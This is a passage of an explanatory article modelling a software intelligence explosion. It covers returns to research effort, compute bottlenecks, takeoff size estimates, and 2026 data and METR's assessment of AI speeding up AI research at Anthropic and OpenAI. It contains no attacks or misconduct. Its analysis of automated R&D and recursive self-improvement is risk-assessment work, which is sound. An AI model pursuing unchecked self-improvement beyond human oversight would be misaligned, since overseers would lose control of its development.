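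The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$ to get the growth rate:

$$g = \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of software quality divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

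Full automation links the two quantities. Once AI systems do all the research, a developer that makes them twice as efficient can run twice as many on the same chips, so $E = kA$ for some constant $k$. Substituting this gives

$$g = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of $A$ now doubles the labour, which multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, but it also makes ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by $2^{\beta}$. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research effort, $r = \lambda/\beta$. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if $r$ is below 1, progress slows down. A company that takes chips from its customers to stay ahead of a rival raises $k$ and so the starting pace, but it doesn't change $r$.

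Researchers can estimate $r$ from past progress. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in labour exactly offsets the growing difficulty of improving it. If software quality doubles $n$ times for each doubling of labour, then $2^{\lambda} = 2^{\beta n}$, so $n = \lambda/\beta = r$. On Bloom's figures for computer chips, 21 doublings of performance took a little over four doublings of research effort, so $r$ was about 5. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom's measure of effort includes spending on equipment, so the figure for extra researchers alone would be lower.

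### Ten times as fast in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example in which $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01. These are averages over three fields of AI research, taken from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, and takes about 76% as long as the previous one. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double $\log_2(10)/0.39$ times, or about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements have recently taken to halve the compute needed for training:

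$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, and software quality would be 512 times its starting level. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks. If the pattern continued, infinitely many more doublings would occur in the next two months, because the equation has no minimum generation time.

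A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is hard to believe, since it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that their estimates of $r$ are reasonable even if those of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are not. Although $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, the speed of the acceleration also depends on $\lambda$. The table below keeps $r$ at 1.39 and lowers $\lambda$.

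| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Doublings needed | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 9 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 12 | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 89% | 20 | 37 months |

*In every row $r$ is 1.39 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.*

The time more than doubles from the top row to the bottom row, although the returns to research effort are the same. An estimate of $r$ alone is therefore not enough to predict how rapid a takeoff would be.

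### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of $r$ come from research by people. For each field, Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast the field's algorithms had improved. Their central estimates of $r$ lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The table gives the 90% credible intervals, each of which contains the true value with 90% probability if the model is right. It also shows what the ends of each interval would mean for a takeoff if $\lambda$ were 1.

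| Field | 90% interval for $r$ | Each doubling, at the low end | Each doubling, at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 | takes 30% longer than the last | takes 30% less time |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 | takes three times as long | takes 35% less time |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 | takes 4% less time | takes 38% less time |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. In the other two fields, the data are compatible both with a strong acceleration and with progress that fades after full automation. The intervals understate the uncertainty, because calculating them involves assuming that the equation and the measurements are correct.

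Several problems could make the estimates too high. Researchers' compute grew very fast in the years the data cover, so some of the progress the model attributes to researchers may have depended on larger computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. In a takeoff with a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have no new scales to explore. The equation also comes from the study of whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year. It has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, which is the problem Trammell raised.

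Other problems could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out post-training and scaffolding, which have improved AI systems a great deal. They also assume that a more capable system is worth only proportionately more researchers, although having more researchers may not make up for a lack of talent.

The proxy for research effort could bias the estimates in either direction. Ho and Whitfill note that language models use residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on computer vision research, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind these models. If the missing research grew more slowly than the counted research, true effort doubled fewer times than the count suggests, and each doubling achieved more.

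Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that uses data on OpenAI instead of papers. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while better algorithms made training language models about three times as efficient each year. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort, since it accounted for roughly that share of research spending. These figures imply that $r$ is about 0.96, just below the threshold. However, they omit outside researchers, whose ideas OpenAI also used and whose numbers and compute probably grew more slowly. Including them would raise $r$, perhaps above 1.

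### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Adding researchers may not help much if they have no chips to test their ideas on. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to a software-only explosion. The objection's strength depends on how well more thought can make up for fewer experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute, for example by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If $\sigma$ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however much labour the developer adds.

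The condition for an explosion changes accordingly. In the notation used here, with $\gamma$ as the weight of compute in research effort, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive these conditions:

| Elasticity of substitution | Software progress explodes if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | $\lambda > \beta$ | $r$ is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | $(1-\gamma)\lambda > \beta$ | $r$ is well above 1 |
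| Below 1 | $\beta < 0$ | ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the bottom row implausible because it would allow a fixed number of human researchers to produce an explosion without help from AI.

The estimate of $\sigma$ is based on how four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded as compute became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace labour, the developers should have bought much more compute per researcher. The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, give a $\sigma$ of 2.58. On this evidence, a lack of chips would not prevent an explosion.

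Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a developer could run at the scale of its largest models. The estimate of $\sigma$ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two specifications lead to different conclusions about the same change in spending. Over the decade, compute's share of research costs grew while the share spent on wages shrank. Measured per unit of computation, compute was getting cheaper, so the developers seem to have switched to the cheaper input, as they would if compute could replace labour. But the largest models grew so fast that the price of a single experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Measured this way, the developers were spending more and more on an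 input that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

The data are too weak to show which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu did not have yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every developer always used a third as much compute for research as for training, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same every year, so the data can't show how much changing that number matters. They acknowledge that the lower estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The higher estimate is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. That is below the threshold of 1, though not reliably different from it.

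A $\sigma$ near zero is also hard to reconcile with past progress. If the number of large experiments had stayed constant and researchers could achieve nothing without more of them, algorithms should have improved more and more slowly as ideas got harder to find. As far as anyone can tell, they have improved at a fairly steady rate. One explanation is that researchers got better at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that people can already predict some large-scale results from very small runs, and that further research could improve these predictions. But the predictions would have to keep improving. If researchers can always learn from runs a thousandth of the size, they have a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number still doesn't grow over time. More efficient algorithms don't increase it either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments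 and training in the same proportion.

### What a compute ceiling would allow

A ceiling on research effort could still be high. If $\sigma$ is about 0.83, the value in one of Forethought's examples, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold, according to the same note. If labour and compute start with equal weight, the largest possible speed-up is $0.5^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$, which here is about $2^5 = 32$. But the ceiling falls quickly as $\sigma$ gets smaller, and at 0.5 unlimited labour only doubles the pace.

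Progress would slow again, because research effort could rise no further while ideas kept getting harder to find. Suppose unlimited labour arrives at once, progress becomes 32 times as fast, and $\beta$ is 1. Each doubling of software quality then takes twice as long as the one before, and after five doublings progress is back to its original pace. If a doubling took 4.5 months before the speed-up, those five take about 4.5 months in total, instead of nearly two years at the old pace. A compute bottleneck could therefore allow a short burst of progress while preventing a self-sustaining acceleration.

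Ho and Whitfill also consider the case where $\sigma$ is exactly 1. Research effort then has no ceiling, but adding labour without compute raises it less than proportionally. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, doubling labour alone multiplies research effort by only $2^{1/3}$, an increase of about 26%. The effective returns are then a third of the original $r$, which puts all their central estimates below 1 and reduces the highest from 1.9 to about 0.6. This is a more serious problem for the model than the width of the intervals, because it requires only a moderate assumption about substitution. Better data could change the result, and Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to measure how much the budget affects what they discover.

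Developers need chips to train and run models as well as for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list training compute and inference compute as separate possible bottlenecks, along with human labour for any work that AI cannot do. Data could also be a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress, although AI systems can produce their own training data in fields like programming, where a computer can check the results.

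### How large an explosion could be

Even if $r$ is above 1, the explosion could be small or slow. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates its size with a model that adds an initial speed-up and an upper limit. The simulation begins when an AI developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on.

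Davidson and Houlden estimate that these systems would immediately speed up software progress to between 2 and 32 times its 2020 to 2024 pace, with a median of 8. This is far less than the 900-fold increase in labour, partly because the researchers would have to share the same chips for experiments. The estimate draws on surveys of AI researchers and on a simple economic calculation, which gave figures of about 10 to 28. They chose a lower median because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

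Software can then improve by a factor of between $10^6$ and $10^{16}$ before it reaches its limit. This range comes from comparing the compute needed to train an AI system with an estimate of the computation a person's brain does in a lifetime of learning, and guessing how much better a machine could learn than a person. As software approaches the limit, $r$ falls steadily to zero.

Their starting value for $r$ comes from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which they adjust five times.

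| Reason for the adjustment | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training and scaffolding improve systems further | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no larger computers to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves before full automation | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The adjustments are larger than the distance between the median and the threshold, so small changes in the guesses can reverse the conclusion. For the top row, small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. With 1.7, the final median would be almost exactly 1, and with 2.5 it would be about 1.5. If greater capability added nothing, the median would be 0.6, and progress would slow down from the start.

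The simulations give about a 60% chance that software improvements compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and roughly a 40% chance that they compress three years into four months. The chance of at least ten years' progress in one year is about 20%. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress at the old pace. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say they don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

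Feedback contributes little to the median result. If we run the model's equations with every parameter at its median, the pace of progress rises at most about 15% above its level just after automation, then falls. Most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump. If that pace continued for a year, it would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress by the paper's conversion. The most dramatic outcomes need a strong and lasting acceleration, but a rapid takeoff may not, as in Ord's example of a constant tenfold speed-up. Growth in chips and spending, which the model leaves out, would add to the speed.

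### More researchers, faster researchers or better ones

Effective research labour combines the number, speed and intelligence of researchers, and AI systems could exceed people in any of these. The effect of a 900-fold increase in labour depends heavily on which of them it comes from. With the median assumptions in Davidson and Houlden's model, running 30 copies of each researcher makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and making each copy think 30 times as fast multiplies that by another 5.5, for a total speed-up of about 15. By the same formula, 900 copies at human speed would make progress about 8 times as fast, while a single copy at 900 times human speed would make it 30 times as fast. The difference comes from $\lambda$, which Davidson and Houlden set at 0.6 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's efforts.

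Davidson and Houlden make this distinction only for the initial speed-up. After that, they count any improvement as a doubling of software if it is as useful as having twice as many copies. They illustrate the possible result with a rough guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might provide a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

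Converting intelligence into a number of researchers is much harder than converting speed. Chan and colleagues distinguish two measures of software quality. If $A$ measures how efficiently a system runs, doubling $A$ doubles the number of copies, and $E = kA$ follows by arithmetic. If $A$ measures how efficiently developers can train a system, doubling $A$ produces a better system rather than twice as many copies. The equation then holds only if the gain in ability is equivalent to exactly doubling the number of researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. Yet the available estimates of $r$ for AI research use training efficiency.

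The model fits most naturally when AI systems become cheaper to run without becoming smarter, which is why Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something like a lower limit on what could happen, because a developer could also use AI research to make the systems more intelligent and would presumably choose the best combination. (Ord uses the letter $r$ for the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$, which exceeds 1 under the same condition but usually has a different value.)

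A model in which identical researchers multiply does not show how AI would get far beyond human level, so it leaves open whether the process is a takeoff at all. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could barely write a coherent page, would arguably have little effect on the world. They think that modelling intelligence itself could either raise or lower $r$. It could raise $r$ because a small gain in intelligence may be worth many extra researchers, or lower it because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. A model that replaces intelligence with labour therefore does not test Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

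### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models AI research as many tasks, some of which only people can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. In this model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other in the long run.

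If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold everything back. Tadepalli gives a formula for the most research that a fixed human staff could do with unlimited AI labour, relative to what it could do alone:

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do, and $\sigma$ now measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. With Tadepalli's central value of $\sigma = 0.61$, automating half of the tasks raises research output at most about sixfold, however cheap AI labour becomes. Automating 90% raises the limit to about 370-fold. If extra work on one task could not make up at all for too little work on another, the limit at 90% would be only tenfold, as in the bottleneck argument that Thorstad used.

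If AI improves only in capability, it can take over more tasks, but the same chips have to do all the work. The number of automated researchers therefore stays fixed while ideas keep getting harder to find. Systems that run faster or need less compute would solve this problem, but smarter systems would solve it only if they also did more work per chip.

Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each condition, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, he compares the rate at which algorithms reduce the cost of a given task with the growth in research staff. This return is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he combines measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete with data on how research work is divided between short and long tasks. On these data, each time that length doubles, AI can do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The capability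 return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. He does not treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose and on past data. The most important unknown is how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of cases with the slowest improvement, but it occurred in 85% of cases in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

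The model only partly separates quality from quantity, because it still treats quality and cost as interchangeable within each task. It counts a system that writes better code for the same money as more efficient rather than more capable. The model also assumes that work divides between short and long tasks in the same pattern at lengths nobody has yet measured. It includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of chips for experiments could stop the acceleration even when both returns are above 1.

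## How strong the feedback was in 2026

The software-only model describes what happens once AI does all the research. In 2026, people still chose the research questions and supervised most of the work, so a better AI system added less to research labour than the model assumes. Cunningham and colleagues used data available by September 2026 to estimate roughly how much each improvement in AI contributed to the next. Their estimate suggests that this feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself but was getting stronger.

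### Three steps in the loop

The loop in their model has three steps. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues measure each step by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips if

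$$r \times \varepsilon_{C,A} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} > 1$$

Here $r$ measures the returns to research effort, as in the software-only model, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how strongly research effort responds to capability.

The condition follows from the earlier growth equation. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency leads, through better AI, to $e$% more research effort. The extra effort raises the growth rate by $\lambda e$%, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by $\beta$%. Growth speeds up only if $\lambda e > \beta$, or equivalently $re > 1$. In the software-only model with full automation, research labour doubles whenever efficiency doubles, so $e = 1$ and the condition becomes $r > 1$. When people still do much of the work, $e$ can be well below 1, and an $r$ slightly above 1 is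 then not enough.

### What one point on the index has to achieve

Cunningham and colleagues put $r$ at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff of leading AI companies and the compute available for experiments.

The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Across models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles. The analysis assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount, since it lets the same chips do twice as much.

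If $r$ is 1, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to raise it by about 15% (ln 2 / 4.5). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Over 4.5 points, that is 48% more research effort instead of the 100% needed. The product of the three terms, which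 measures the strength of the loop, is then slightly under 0.6.

With a loop of this strength, progress would slow if a company stopped hiring people and buying chips. If efficiency tripled each year at the start, the first doubling would take seven to eight months. With $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both at 1, the next would take about ten months and the one after that about 14.

### How far off the estimate could be

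The calculation is very sensitive to its inputs. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| AI made staff twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Research effort grew fivefold a year | 23% | 9% | 0.38 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |

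Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures how much faster people do their own tasks, which is more than research as a whole speeds up, because research also needs compute. On average, staff would have had to become about 12 times as productive over the 16 points to meet the condition.

The third row is plausible because AI companies now use much more compute to run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort grew faster than threefold a year, past progress took more effort than the calibration assumes, so the returns were lower.

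The bottom row uses one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list for algorithmic progress across the whole process of building a model. Another estimate of the same progress is 3.5-fold a year. The choice between these estimates alone can determine whether the loop passes the threshold. Outsiders have little chance of settling which is right, because AI companies have published very little since 2024 about the compute used to train models.

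An average over 16 points can also hide a large change. Suppose the first eight points made staff only 17% more productive and the last eight brought them to four times their original productivity. The loop would have reached the threshold in the second half, even though the average would still be 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the response has been rising. They observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Chan and colleagues, drawing on an earlier version of the calibration, think gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

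Older estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer provide another check on the most uncertain term. They imply that one point on the index is worth about 15 to 30% more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this figure by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers to find how much it adds to research effort. If a point is worth 30%, the loop reaches the threshold when that share is slightly more than half, but if it is worth 15%, the loop falls just short even when all research spending goes to running AI researchers. No company has published the share, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. This calculation therefore also suggests that the loop is below the threshold, though the estimates behind it are old and come from different tasks.

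### What AI companies disclosed

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on their use of AI in research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The 80% covers only production code that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

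*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, by a measure Anthropic published in September. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of it with full autonomy. To measure this, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, messages and documents, and grouped them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded each category on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

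The share of tasks rose strikingly over six months, but it doesn't measure speed. In Tadepalli's model, where people and AI divide tasks between them, automating 26% of the work raises research output at most about 2.2-fold, using the central value for how well one task can make up for another. The grading is also a weakness, because one Claude model judged how much another had contributed. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to let independent evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company.

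OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, until June 2026, the coding agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. These agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a code editor. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

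If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, these agents would have made OpenAI's research labour about four times as large. But running time is a poor measure of output, because an agent that runs for eight hours may do a week's work or repeat the same mistake all day. OpenAI found that agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but that humans had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI also had much more compute than in 2025, so it is hard to know how much of the increase was due to AI.

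### Why code and opinions are weak evidence

An eightfold increase in code implies a smaller increase in research. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the gain in research output by assuming that a line of new code is as useful as a line of old code. In one standard economic model, if researchers spent half their time on coding before AI, eight times the code gives $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8, times the output. Output more than doubled in all the economic models METR tried. But AI may write longer code than people do for the same purpose, and Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

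AI also leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic did not gain four years of progress, because nobody would have spent four years on the job.

METR (2026) surveyed technical workers to try to separate gains in speed, meaning how much less time a task takes, from gains in value, meaning how much more useful work somebody gets done. Speed can rise much more than value if people switch to less important tasks that AI does quickly. Respondents reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, according to Cunningham and colleagues, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Some respondents were not AI researchers, and some lacked access to the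 best models, so the two figures need not conflict.

Anthropic's fourfold figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of its research teams. The company asked them to compare their output with Mythos Preview to their output without any AI, on projects they would have been working on anyway. This wording excludes extra low-value projects, but respondents still had to imagine working without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in the company's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

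Controlled trials avoid this reliance on opinion, but they have become harder to run. In a 2025 trial, AI made experienced software developers slower. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer systems, the study lost some developers and tasks because the developers expected AI to help a great deal. It therefore missed the cases where AI was likely to be most useful, and METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. Surveys probably overstate the gain and the newer trials probably understate it, so the plausible range is wide.

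Even an accurate productivity figure wouldn't show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a productivity uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, took this to mean an uplift of about 40-fold, which it considered far too high, and guessed fivefold instead. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

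Better data would help more than further argument about these conversions. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They also suggest a randomised trial in which research teams get models of different ability, to measure how much more the teams with better models achieve. Such a trial would directly estimate how research effort responds to capability, which none of the published figures does.

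### Measuring progress itself

A more direct approach is to check whether AI is improving faster than before. METR did this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on released and unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

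According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate of the speed-up is 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or that other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

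METR's judgement that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI was not yet doing much research. Around that time, developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can therefore have as large an effect as the one METR measured. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

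Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis matters because a shortage of chips for experiments is one of the main reasons to expect the feedback to weaken. METR called much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations.

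It may seem that a doubled pace refutes the calculation that put the loop below the threshold, but the two are compatible. Suppose the loop has a strength of 0.56, and staff and chips keep growing at their old rates. Each unit of progress brings another 0.56 units, which bring about 0.31 more, and so on:

$$1 + 0.56 + 0.56^2 + 0.56^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.56} \approx 2.3$$

Progress would then gradually rise to about 2.3 times its old rate and stay there as long as people kept adding staff and chips. At a feedback strength of 0.8, the pace would rise fivefold, and at 0.9 tenfold. The feedback could therefore produce a rapid takeoff without ever becoming self-sustaining.

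One measurement of a doubled pace cannot show whether the loop is levelling off or about to pass the threshold. Further measurements could, especially if they separated the effect of AI from that of growth in staff and compute. Forecasts made before METR's assessment were not very accurate. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

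### Tests of research ability

The feedback will depend increasingly on whether AI can do the parts of research that people still do. AI is already very good at improving something when the goal and the way of scoring it are fixed. Anthropic gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code is, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times as fast.

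AI can also design its own experiments when the results can be clearly scored. In another test, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

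Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with research ideas, tested them and wrote a paper on the results that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They call this an early proof of concept. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Anthropic says Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

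METR tested whether spending more on AI agents that do research keeps producing improvements. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements for much less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues, who describe the test, compare this to picking the apples within easy reach. Running ten times as many of these agents would not make them much more useful, although a more capable model might find further improvements. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact point where their progress nearly stopped is uncertain.

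Judgement is harder to test than engineering. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a person had chosen a poor next step, and had models suggest one instead. A separate Claude model, with access to how each session ended, rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 better than the person's choice in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%. The increase is evidence of progress, but the sample favoured the models because it included only poor human choices. At 127 other moments, where the person's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

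Anthropic argues that this weakness may matter less than it seems. New architectures such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling systems up and fixing whatever breaks. If AI does most of that work, each person can direct more research. This would speed up research, but people's judgement and the time they have to check results would then limit its pace. Anthropic has already found that its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

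### Narrow and broad capability

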